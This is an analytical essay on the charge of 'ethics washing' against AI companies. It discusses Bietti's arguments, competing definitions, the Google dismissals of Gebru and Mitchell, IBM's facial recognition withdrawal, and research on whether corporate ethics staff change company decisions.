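# Ethics washing as a moral objection: what ethical inquiry is worth when companies commission it

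## Ethics work in companies and the charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing is the practice of signalling a commitment to ethics without acting, or intending to act, in line with it. Critics mostly accuse technology companies of it, and in recent years mostly those that build artificial intelligence (AI). Since the mid-2010s, such companies have published ethical principles, hired philosophers, opened offices to review their own products, appointed boards of outsiders and paid for university research. "Ethics" here includes questions about what counts as fair treatment, which risks are acceptable and how much a company owes to people who never bought anything from it.

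In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Bietti (2020) argued that moral inquiry usually loses much of its worth when a company commissions it, and that something can be wrong even when the people doing the work are sincere. This is a wider complaint than the usual charge of ethics washing, which is that the ethics on display is fake. She published a fuller version in *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*.

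### What companies do in the name of ethics

The most visible form is a published list of principles. Ben Green, who edited the special issue, cites a count of 36 prominent AI principles documents from companies, governments and others. Two of them appeared in 2014 and sixteen in 2018. They tend to cover the same themes (fairness, privacy, accountability, transparency). Google's list, as Bietti described it in 2021, called for AI to be socially beneficial, safe and accountable, and not to create or reinforce bias. The AI company Anthropic's current constitution for its model Claude is a rather different kind of document, which sets out how the model should act and why.

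Some companies also employ in-house ethicists. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, appointed the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin to a post called "Philosopher" from May 2026. According to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, he works on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Such posts used to be unusual. When a friend told the political philosopher Iason Gabriel in 2017 that he should apply to DeepMind, the suggestion was not an obvious one, according to Baird's *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’* (2026). By June 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was telling young people to study philosophy and saying that his company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers,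 according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). A week later, American public radio ran an item on the trend, Mohammad, Detrow and Yu's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026).

Some companies have an ethics office, which *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) defines as a part of an organisation that works with the other parts to bring operations into line with ethical values. Its examples include Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use. According to Microsoft's website, which Bietti quotes, Microsoft's office sets the company's rules and governance processes, while a separate committee advises the leadership. An outsider cannot tell from an office's name alone whether it has the power to stop a product.

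An ethics board usually consists of people from outside the company. Facebook set up an Oversight Board of external experts to rule on contested posts. Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, had an ethics board that recognised the need for public oversight of facial recognition. Google announced its own advisory council in March 2019, but it lasted only nine days.

Finally, companies fund outside research. Shevlin (2026) lists on his CV a $50,000 research gift from Google for work on AI, empathy and human-AI relationships. Companies also sponsor professorships and conferences. Bietti names Palantir, Google and Facebook as frequent funders of major conferences in law, computer science and privacy. Through such a gift, a philosopher can be part of a company's ethics work without having been on its staff, though the gift is not evidence that anyone has changed a conclusion to suit the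 funder.

The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports Joel Khalili's view, published in *Wired*, that the greatest fear about AI companies hiring philosophers is ethics washing. On his account, a company that hires a philosopher signals that its models are advanced enough to deserve the attention of serious people and that it cares about safety. Both messages are good for business, whatever the philosopher goes on to do.

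### From whitewash to ethics washing

The term "ethics washing" comes from "whitewashing", which means covering a wall's stains with cheap paint and has long also meant covering up a wrong. "Greenwashing" came before "ethics washing" and applied the same image to companies that mislead consumers about their environmental record or the environmental benefits of what they sell. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, describes ethics washing as appearing to take an ethical worry about AI seriously and then tactfully dismissing it with a meaningless kitemark (the British stamp of product quality). He compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

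An early discussion of ethics washing in print is Wagner's short essay *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018). In a note, Wagner credits the term to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner criticised policy makers as much as companies. He argued that everyone agreed something must be done about technology, but few could say what, and ethics was an option that sounded like action but bound nobody. He called ethics the new "industry self-regulation", meaning rules that an industry sets and enforces for itself.

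Wagner gave two examples. One was a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had by then received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this. The other was the European Commission's 2018 plan to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner was baffled that the Commission did not simply apply the Charter, which is already law. When the same rights are restated as ethical guidelines, companies can choose whether to comply, and people whose rights are violated have no legal remedy under the guidelines.

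Wagner thought that using ethics as a substitute for law damaged ethics too, and he proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously. Its makers should involve the affected parties early and regularly, allow independent outside oversight, explain how they reach decisions, and justify their choice of values. They should also not substitute ethics for fundamental rights, and they should say what happens when their commitments conflict with existing law. He judged that neither DeepMind nor the Commission met many of these conditions.

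The term "ethics washing" spread in 2019. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that wrote the Commission's guidelines. After the drafters removed a set of "red lines", including bans on lethal autonomous weapons and on the scoring of citizens, he called the guidelines ethics washing. *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024) treats his attack as the moment when the issue took off. In the same year as that attack, Luciano Floridi proposed the name "bluewashing". It did not catch on, which Yang and Du (2025), in *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*, attribute to blue having no natural tie to digital technology like the one green has to ecology.

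*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) traces both ethics washing and greenwashing to the fact that outsiders can rarely check a company's technical claims. But Yang and Du point to a difference between the two: nearly everyone accepts that protecting the environment is good, whereas AI ethics has no single agreed standard, so a company can choose the principles that suit what it already does.

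### Signalling plus something else

A definition that depended on first settling the correct ethical standard would therefore be of little use. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade avoid the problem by measuring a company against its own announcements. They searched the academic database Web of Science in April 2024, found only 20 English-language documents on ethics washing, and looked at the 15 that defined it, along with some works these cited. All the definitions fitted one schema: *ethics washing is signalling about ethics plus X, where X is an intention or a behaviour that is not sufficiently in line with the signal.*

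Under the first half of the schema, a company that pollutes a river and has never mentioned its values is behaving badly but not ethics washing. The authors found four main candidates for X in the literature. Two are behaviours: spreading falsehoods or exaggerations about one's ethics, and failing to do what one's stated commitments require. The other two are intentions: to improve one's public image and to hold off regulation.

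Writers differ over whether to define ethics washing by intention. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues describe it as invoking ethical principles with no real intention of taking them seriously. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade define it by behaviour because outsiders can observe behaviour, though they do not claim that intentions are irrelevant. Two Chinese philosophers, Yang and Du, require both a hypocritical motive and a false result. In their account, a company facing an ethical problem takes a step that will not solve it, then puts out misleading information to make the step look like a solution, and the public is misled.

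Larkfield, an invented company, sells software that ranks job applicants. It has pledged not to put any product on sale until an independent tester has checked it for bias.

In the first year, the founders sincerely intend to keep the pledge, but testing falls behind schedule and half the products ship unchecked. In the second year, new managers take over who don't care about the pledge. Because the legislature is considering a law on hiring software, the managers have every product tested and publicise the results, but they plan to stop as soon as the bill fails. It fails in the third year, and they end the testing but leave the pledge on the website.

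| Is Larkfield ethics washing? | Intention account | Behaviour account | Account that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one: sincere, but products go untested | No | Yes | No |
| Year two: insincere, but every product tested | Yes | No | No |
| Year three: insincere, and no testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The founders' sincerity does not help an applicant whom a biased product rejects in year one, which is a reason to prefer the behaviour account if the question is who gets hurt. Year two gives a reason against it, because someone who relied on the pledge would feel deceived on learning of the managers' plan, yet an observer who looked only at conduct would have nothing to report until the following year.

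The intention account is also ambiguous. Suppose the second-year managers had wanted to head off the bill but had meant to keep testing permanently, because tested software sells. They would have signalled for the sake of public relations and regulation, two of the four candidates for X, but they would also have fully intended to keep their word. It seems odd to call that washing. A restaurant that advertises its clean kitchen to attract customers, and keeps the kitchen clean, has not deceived anyone. Bietti grants that there is nothing wrong in principle with a business promoting itself. So a selfish motive is probably not enough on its own, and an intention account does better if it requires the absence of any real plan to comply.

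In real cases, outsiders rarely know what managers are thinking. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The philosopher Oisín Keohane mentions the refusal in the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026), where he also warns that anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it. On the behaviour account, the refusal counts in the company's favour because the company acted in line with a signal and turned away a powerful customer. But this is one decision, and it does not settle how the company behaves elsewhere.

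### Instrumental, intrinsic and final value

Whether a company's ethics is worth anything is a separate question from whether it is genuine. Bietti approaches the question of worth by distinguishing two kinds of value.

Something has instrumental value if it is useful for achieving something else, and it can be useful to one party but not to another. Bietti counts reputation and profit among the results that ethics work may bring about, so a review that pleases investors but changes no product has instrumental value for the company. Her complaint is about the value of its effects on everyone else.

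Bietti regards moral inquiry as having "intrinsic value", meaning that it is worth engaging in as a process, particularly for the people who do it. An evening of chess with a friend can have value in the same way, even if nothing comes of it. Moral inquiry can have intrinsic value and also be useful for its results.

Philosophers often use "intrinsic" more strictly, for the value a thing has purely because of what it is like in itself. They use another term, "final value", for the value of whatever is worth having for its own sake, even if that worth depends on its relations to other things. For example, the owner of a wedding ring would want the original rather than a perfect copy, because of who gave it and when. Harcourt has a better example, though he uses it for another purpose. At a railway station he once saw a note taped to the back of a cash register, telling the staff to smile when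 they gave change, and he wondered what a smile to order is really worth. Such a smile may look exactly like a spontaneous one, but the reason for it is different.

Bietti's claim about inquiry is closer to the smile example than to the chess example. She holds that moral argument loses some of its special worth when people engage in it to earn money or please an employer, so its worth depends on its relation to something outside it. She calls this worth "intrinsic", but "final value" is arguably the more exact term.

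### Bietti's three arguments

Bietti uses these terms to make three arguments against corporate ethics work. First, it generally has little instrumental value, because the conditions it is done under, chiefly the company's control, prevent it from doing much good for society. Second, it generally lacks the intrinsic value of moral inquiry, because the people doing it are not free to follow a question beyond the limits their employer sets. Third, even good and sincere work can do harm, because the appearance of ethics can win public acceptance for objectionable conduct and make alternatives harder to imagine.

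None of the three depends on showing that a company broke a promise. Suppose Larkfield had meant its pledge and kept it, so that it was innocent on every account in the table. One could still ask whether its testers were free to question whether job applicants should be ranked automatically at all, and whether the public had stopped asking questions because of the certificate on the box. Bietti also uses "ethics washing" for much of this, which extends the term well beyond the schema of signal and mismatch.

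Bietti concludes that corporate ethics efforts are "by and large wrong". She allows for exceptions to this generalisation, which she bases on individual cases and other scholars' research rather than a systematic count of companies. She also insists that moral philosophy is what shows the efforts to be wrong, so she resists what she calls ethics bashing, the dismissal of ethics as such because companies misuse the word. A critic who says that an ethics board serves its company at the public's expense has already taken a moral position, and Bietti thinks no one can make that criticism from a neutral position outside morality.

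## The argument that ethics work inside companies does little good

Bietti's first argument is about what corporate ethics work achieves for people outside the company. Bietti does not set it out in premises, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A company decides what its ethics staff and ethics bodies may work on, pays for the work, and keeps it within its own walls.
2. The company also takes the final decision on whatever they recommend.
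3. Ethics work under these conditions mainly serves the company's existing aims.
4. Work that mainly serves a company's existing aims does little good for society.
5. So ethics work inside companies generally does little good for society.

For most in-house posts, nobody would dispute that the company sets the mandate, provides the money and has the final say. Bietti gives an account of how this control blocks good results, which is needed to conclude that the work mainly serves the company. The argument is weakest where it assumes that work mainly serving the company does little for anyone else. Bietti never quite states this premise, but moves directly from saying that these initiatives benefit the industry more than users to saying that their value for society is limited.

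Bietti's wording of the conclusion also varies. In one place she says corporate ethics work "does not have beneficial effects on individuals and society", and in another that it has a "small positive impact". If the first claim were meant without exception, one useful veto would refute it. But she hedges with "more often than not", so the claim worth testing is that the benefit is usually small.

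### How a company's control blocks the benefit

The mandate a company gives its ethics staff limits the questions they can raise. The in-house philosophers and ethics boards that Bietti discusses review products and advise on policies within the existing business model. She thinks they can hardly initiate a strong push for data minimisation (collecting as little personal data as possible), antitrust enforcement, or red lines on the use of AI in policing and credit scoring. IBM's AI Ethics Board is an example. According to IBM (2024), the board's mission includes keeping the company's use of AI consistent with its values, and one of the board's main jobs is to assess proposed uses and set guardrails for them. This procedure suits harms that come from a particular use, but if the harm comes from how the company makes money, the board may never receive a proposal to assess.

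A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the company's ethics board, so the people who answer for IBM's results can overrule the people who review its ethics. They may rarely need to, because staff learn which recommendations get through and stop making the others. Management also controls the budget and can cut ethics teams. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, reported such cuts while the largest companies were racing to release AI products. Once a team has gone, there may be nobody left to check whether engineers acted on its advice.

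Secrecy does harm even when the internal work is good. Bietti notes that Microsoft's AI ethics board does not disclose the reasons for its decisions, and Apple has kept its in-house philosopher from appearing in public. People affected by a product can't contest reasoning they never see, regulators can't cite it, and other companies can't learn from it. If reviewers at one firm discover that a lending model discriminates and tell only their own sales team, the customer can take the same idea to another firm.

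The company also chooses who does the ethics work. The board members quoted in IBM's 2024 report are all IBM executives or researchers, including a general manager for AI software. This kind of selection can block a benefit before any of the other conditions matters, because the company has no objections to suppress if it chooses people who wouldn't raise them. Bietti sees a looser version outside the company, where firms choose which academics to fund and whose ideas to promote. But selection doesn't always produce compliant staff. Google hired Timnit Gebru, who was already known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour.

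### Two dismissals at Google

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and their dismissals are Bietti's main evidence that companies police their ethics staff. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. She had written it with colleagues at Google and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington.

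MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the paper. Training large language models takes a great deal of energy and money, which favours rich organisations. The collections of text used are too large for anyone to audit for racist or abusive language. The paper also raised concerns that potential profits from ever larger models were drawing research away from other approaches, and that fluent machine text makes it easy to fool people. These concerns bore on Google's income, because its search engine already used a language model called BERT.

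Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had given Google a day's notice when it required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru says she told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, then waited two months for their comments. She says a senior manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the following week. By her account, criticisms of the paper were in a confidential document that her manager could read to her, and the company would not tell her who had written them. Dean says that she said she would leave unless Google revealed the reviewers' names and met other conditions,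 and that Google accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Google fired Mitchell the following February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). A source told Axios that she had been searching company emails for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination.

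Bietti writes that Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs for "writing allegedly controversial papers" and for pushing a prosocial agenda inside the company. Google disputes this in Gebru's case, and it poorly describes the stated grounds in Mitchell's. But Bietti's argument does not depend on this claim. Even if Dean's email is entirely accurate, Google's managers had the power to hold back a paper about the dangers of a technology that Google sold, based on a review by people they would not name to its author. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

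The effect on the researchers who stay may matter more than the loss of the two who left. Bender would not name her Google co-authors for fear of repercussions, and she worried about a chilling effect on later research. If a researcher drops a topic after seeing a colleague leave, the public loses a finding without anyone outside the company knowing.

The paper still came out, at a conference in 2021. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest. According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), Google changed how it handles research and staff departures but would not say what its inquiry had found. The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021) quotes Gebru as responding that Google now planned to do some of what she had presumably "got fired asking for". Bietti remarks that the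 backlash shows how much instrumental value public pressure can have. The example is awkward for both sides, because the good effects began with in-house research but most came only after the quarrel became public. In her email, Gebru had already drawn the same lesson about the hiring of women, telling colleagues to stop writing internal documents and to think about pressure from outside.

### Why IBM gave up facial recognition

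Bietti's other main case is meant to show that real change comes from political pressure. In June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Within days Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police forces until there were federal rules. Bietti attributes IBM's decision to political pressure after the death of George Floyd in police custody in Minneapolis, not to the company's internal ethics processes.

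She is probably right about the outside pressure, but it began much earlier. Rivero (2020), in *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program*, traces the decision to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Gebru, who was then at Microsoft Research. They tested commercial systems and found the widest gap in IBM's, which was 34.4 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. IBM responded with a set of a million photographs of more varied faces, which caused another scandal because IBM had taken them from Flickr without asking the people in them. In September 2019 IBM quietly withdrew the tool that let developers buy face detection. An IBM representative said the decisions had taken months, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). An unnamed source in The Nation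 Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020) said human rights and privacy advocates had criticized the technology for more than two years.

It is harder to say whether IBM's own ethics board contributed. In Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), the board's co-chair says that early in the pandemic a client asked for facial recognition that could detect fevers and face coverings. The board refused because it judged that manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy. Reuters puts the public withdrawal six months later, which is hard to reconcile with the date of the pandemic, but the refusal does seem to have come first. In *Responsible Use of Technology*, Ganapini (2021) treats IBM's rethinking of facial recognition as a sign that it was serious about building values into its products. (She discloses that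 she was working with an IBM team whose leader co-chairs the board.) None of this shows that the board caused the withdrawal, since it may have been responding to the same critics as everyone else at IBM. If so, Bietti's contrast between outside pressure and internal process is a little too sharp, because outside criticism can reach a decision through an internal board.

The episode is also weaker evidence of the power of outside pressure than it first seems. Facial recognition was a very small part of IBM's business, and a financial analyst quoted in The Nation Thailand's report expected little effect on IBM's finances. Getting a company to give up a core product would be a much harder test of outside pressure.

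IBM did not stay away from matching faces either. In July 2023 the Home Office (2023), Britain's interior ministry, published the award notice for a new biometrics platform. Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM had won the £54.7 million contract and that the platform would let immigration and police officers match a photograph against a database. In September 2020 IBM had called this kind of matching the type of facial recognition most likely to lead to mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM denied breaking its pledge, saying that the platform was not general-purpose, was not for mass surveillance and could not take in video. According to TechSpot, Krishna's original post had by then disappeared from IBM's website, apparently in early 2022.

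Even if we accept IBM's denial, the company was deciding for itself what "general-purpose" meant. When IBM withdrew, Katie McInnis of Consumer Reports welcomed the move but complained that companies were still making these decisions by their own definitions of human rights. Outside pressure had won a voluntary promise, but IBM kept the final say over what the promise covered, as it does over its ethics board.

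### Serving the company and serving everyone else

Even if Bietti is right about all the blocking conditions, and corporate ethics work mainly serves the company, it doesn't follow that other people get little out of it. An insurer that sends an engineer to check a factory's sprinklers is protecting its own money, but the workers are still safer as a result. The company may get most of the benefit, but if the total is very large, even a tenth of it may be worth having for everyone else.

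Bietti reasonably replies that ethics matters most at moments of breakdown, when a company's goals clearly conflict with the interests of society. The insurer and the workers both want working sprinklers, so a company might well have fixed that sort of problem without an ethicist. Where interests conflict, the person with the final say has a reason to ignore the ethicist's advice. On this view, the benefits of ethics work inside companies are mostly those that require little sacrifice from the company.

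A case reported by Reuters is a good test of this reply. In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud business to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. The unit expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. An ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, because a system that learned from past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee then ruled out all deals related to creditworthiness until the problem was solved. That decision set a red line on credit scoring, one of the things Bietti said an ethics board could hardly initiate.

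Still, the refusal applied only to Google, and the committee told the sales team that the company hoped to develop such products one day. The refusal may also have protected Google, since discriminatory lending is illegal in many countries. But it does show that an internal committee can turn away business that the sales team wants.

Other cases support the same conclusion. Microsoft spent more than two years debating software that imitates a person's voice, then released it with a requirement to verify the speaker's consent. Google held back new services for reading emotions. According to Fortune (2022), it also declined to build a system that would judge how stressed callers were from their breathing and tone. However, the companies' own ethics chiefs described these vetoes to Reuters, and they had little reason to volunteer the cases they lost. The vetoes refute the claim that internal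 ethics work never helps anyone, but testing the claim that it usually helps very little would also require knowing how many objections failed.

### Compared with what?

A benefit is large or small only in comparison with something, and people who disagree about corporate ethics are often making different comparisons.

One way to judge a company's ethics work is to compare it with doing none. Technology companies acknowledged to Reuters that in about 2016 they were still launching chatbots and photo-tagging services with few ethical safeguards, and dealing with misuse or bias afterwards. Compared with that, an ethics committee that sometimes says no looks like an improvement, unless it does harm elsewhere.

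People who do ethics work inside companies might do more good outside them. Bietti seems to have this in mind, because she proposes that philosophers and boards have mandates that extend beyond the company and funding that does not come mainly from it. *Gender Shades* is the obvious example of outside work that succeeded. Buolamwini and Gebru were free to publish it, and in January 2019 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Raji showed in a follow-up study that the companies had since reduced the biases in their systems. But Gebru worked at Microsoft, whose product was among those criticised in *Gender Shades*, so working for a company doesn't always prevent this sort of research. Outsiders also tend to get involved late. Buolamwini and Gebru could test only products that were already on sale, whereas Google's committee stopped the lending project before anyone had built it.

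The most demanding test of an ethics committee is to compare it with a law. A law applies to every competitor, and a company can't quietly redefine it. Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, told Reuters that companies asked to give up profits for society's sake reply, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?" He wanted regulation partly for that reason. But a law has these advantages only once it exists. The European Union's AI Act, which covers credit scoring among other high-risk uses, did not become law until 2024, more than three years after Google's committee voted. If no law is on the way, it seems unfair to fault an ethics committee for achieving less than a law would. The comparison is fair if the committee makes the law less likely.

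### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show how much depends on that last possibility. Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary seller of hiring software, has set up an ethics office, and that one of its products would treat some applicants unfairly. Someone in the office raises the concern with probability 0.8. If someone raises it, managers give it a proper hearing with probability 0.5, and if they hear it, they change the decision with probability 0.1. The change would be worth 100 units to the public. The expected gain, compared with having no office, is

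0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 4.

Now suppose that legislators are considering a law on hiring software that would be worth 200 units to the public, and that the office makes some of them think the law is unnecessary. Each percentage-point drop in the law's chance of passing reduces its expected benefit by 2 units.

| Fall in the chance of the law | Expected loss | Net effect of the office |
|---|---|---|
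| None | 0 | +4 |
| 1 percentage point | 2 | +2 |
| 2 percentage points | 4 | 0 |
| 5 percentage points | 10 | −6 |

The office does exactly the same work in every row. Whether it is a good thing overall depends on an effect of a few percentage points on a legislature, which the people in the office might never notice. (The gain and the loss have to cover the same period. If the office handles ten such concerns before the law would have come into force, the gain is 40, and a five-point fall no longer outweighs it.)

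The three probabilities don't leave equal room for improvement. If Larkfield's ethicists always spoke up, the gain would rise only from 4 to 5. If managers changed the decision half the time they heard a concern, it would rise to 20. So evidence that managers listen and act would help a defender of corporate ethics work much more than evidence that the staff are sincere and outspoken.

The calculation so far treats all concerns alike, but it can also account for Bietti's point about conflicts of interest. Suppose half the concerns are minor, worth 10 units each, and managers act on 19% of those they hear. The other half are major, worth 190 units each, but they threaten the company's income, and managers act on only 1% of those they hear. The average concern is still worth 100 units, and the average chance of a change is still 0.1. But the expected gain per concern falls from 4 units to 0.76,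 because managers act mostly on the minor concerns. The company could truthfully report that one in ten of the concerns its managers heard had changed a decision, and Bietti could still be right that the public got very little.

The answer also depends on what the office is compared with. An outside group with the same budget might discover only one problem in five, because Larkfield keeps its products secret, but get its way 35% of the time by going to the newspapers. Its expected gain would be 0.2 × 0.35 × 100 = 7, more than the office's original 4. If it discovered only one problem in twenty, its expected gain would be 1.75, and the office would be the better use of the money.

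The dispute therefore depends mostly on how often ethics staff get managers to change an important decision, how that compares with what the same effort would achieve outside the company, and whether the ethics office prevents a law from passing. Researchers can at least ask ethics staff about the first. The effect on legislation is much harder to observe, because nobody can know how a parliament would have voted if the office had not existed.

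## Evidence on whether ethics staff change company decisions

Ethics work inside a company changes a decision only if somebody raises a concern, a manager with enough authority listens, and the manager acts on it. Researchers know a fair amount about the first step because they can ask staff about it. They know much less about the last step because companies rarely let outsiders watch managers decide.

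### Engineers who notice problems and stay quiet

An ethics office depends on engineers to tell it what they are building. In *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, Vlasceanu and Collins (2026) analysed interviews with AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from what people tell them instead of starting from a hypothesis. One category, "ethical awareness without ethical agency", fitted every participant, whatever their experience or employer.

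According to The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), participating engineers readily named problems such as unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain. Many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to add. One thought that the concerns were all valid but that "none of them get raised".

Vlasceanu and Collins trace this silence to five features of the workplace. Engineers who build a component deep inside a product are far from its users, so responsibility seems to belong to someone else. Companies hand ethical questions over to tools and checklists. Leaders reward speed over rigour, and commercial pressure gradually wears down motivation. Engineers also have to make ethical judgements without training for them. The researchers conclude that more ethics training won't solve the problem. This seems slightly at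 odds with the fifth feature, although they could reasonably reply that a trained engineer would still face the other four.

If they are right, the estimate for Larkfield's ethics office was too high, because it assumed that someone raises a concern with probability 0.8. If the office hears of a problem only when an engineer reports it, and engineers report one problem in ten, the expected gain per problem falls from 4 units to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 units. Getting people to speak up about eight problems in ten would then multiply the office's value by eight.

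Interviews can mislead here in two ways. An engineer who shipped a dubious product has an incentive to say that the company left no choice. People who agree to talk to a researcher about AI ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The team plans a larger survey of a broader range of engineers, which should help with the second problem more than the first.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) gives some grounds for this worry. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI, the industry's usual name for such work.) During 2023 the researchers sat in on three meetings of the governance team at one technology organisation and eight meetings of its project teams, and followed four working sessions between a member of the governance team and a data scientist. They had come to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but found the more basic problem that practitioners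 felt little connection with the process and resisted it. The researchers warn against generalising from one organisation. Still, engineers who see nothing to report need different treatment from those who are afraid to report a problem.

### What ethics staff tell researchers

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 studies, while 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, which involves watching people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

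Practitioners in these studies describe progress. Before 2022 they mostly improvised. Some developers came across bias by accident, and others tested for it only after a public incident. Since 2023, many have described regular fairness tests, and some companies have made good documentation part of employees' performance reviews. Vaast, a researcher whose work the review covers, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people in general had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

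But more than 120 of the 161 studies also report that companies often give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Ethics teams are understaffed and have to fit their reviews into product teams' schedules. Some practitioners blamed superficial bias checks on a lack of time. Many studies report that leaders resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

Staff in almost any department would tell an interviewer that they need more people and more time, so the many studies that report this complaint are weaker evidence than they seem. The reports of resistance to costly advice support Bietti's argument better, because they concern the conflicts of interest in which she expects internal ethics to fail.

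*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) distinguishes between whether ethics professionals get a company to adopt new practices and whether those practices change its products. Most of the progress that Deng and colleagues describe is in adopting practices. A company can test every model for bias and release them all regardless of the results. Some practitioners, however, credited a design guide published by Google with alerting them to risks to customers that they had overlooked, although noticing a risk does not ensure that it is removed.

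The review is more informative about what persuades managers. Practitioners often cite regulation, including laws not yet passed, because managers already take legal risk seriously. In two of the studies, work on making AI systems explainable gained support once customers asked for it. Arguments from long-term profit also help, but many practitioners thought they were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

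Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they review. Their conclusions are unflattering to the industry, so this possible bias is less worrying than the gaps in the studies they reviewed. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, and most dealt with older kinds of AI than today's chatbots and agents. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pressures may differ.

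In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the people responsible for handling ethical problems at Silicon Valley companies. They argued that ethics owners must work within three beliefs common in the industry: that talented engineers can sort out ethics for themselves, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. A manager who holds these beliefs will accept a new testing tool much more easily than advice not to launch. According to Deng and colleagues, the research also found organisations that told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias.

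Four years later, Sanna Ali and three co-authors published *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, which drew on 25 interviews with ethics workers and observations at industry workshops. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to express ethical progress in the numerical targets those companies used to measure success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. With little support from their companies, they took a personal risk when they raised a problem, and the risk was greatest for people from marginalised groups. Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google had already shown that such disputes could become very public. The interviews suggest that ethics workers also face a more ordinary risk of using up goodwill with a product team whose help they need the following month.

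### Ethics suppression

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, defines ethics suppression as a situation in which formal oversight has little practical effect on decisions because authority, timing or priorities have shifted against it, or because staff can no longer take a concern to someone with the power to act. Unlike ethics washing, it does not require any signal to the public. If Larkfield had an ethics office that it never advertised, and the office's reports always arrived after the launch, the company would be engaged in ethics suppression but not ethics washing. If it also advertised the office, it would be doing both.

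Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents: company policies, statements by executives and employees, journalism and academic work. For each company, he looked at which ethics structures it had, whether they could influence decisions, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could escalate concerns, and how the structures' influence changed. All four companies had visible ethics structures, but these were often only advisory. As competition grew, reviewers had less time. He found no company that openly rejected ethics.

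His choice of companies weakens the comparison. He required each company to have had a documented controversy, internal dissent or an ethical dispute over AI, so he was bound to find trouble and can't say how common it is elsewhere. All four companies also faced intense competition. With no company under less competition to compare them with, the claim that competition weakens oversight remains a plausible guess.

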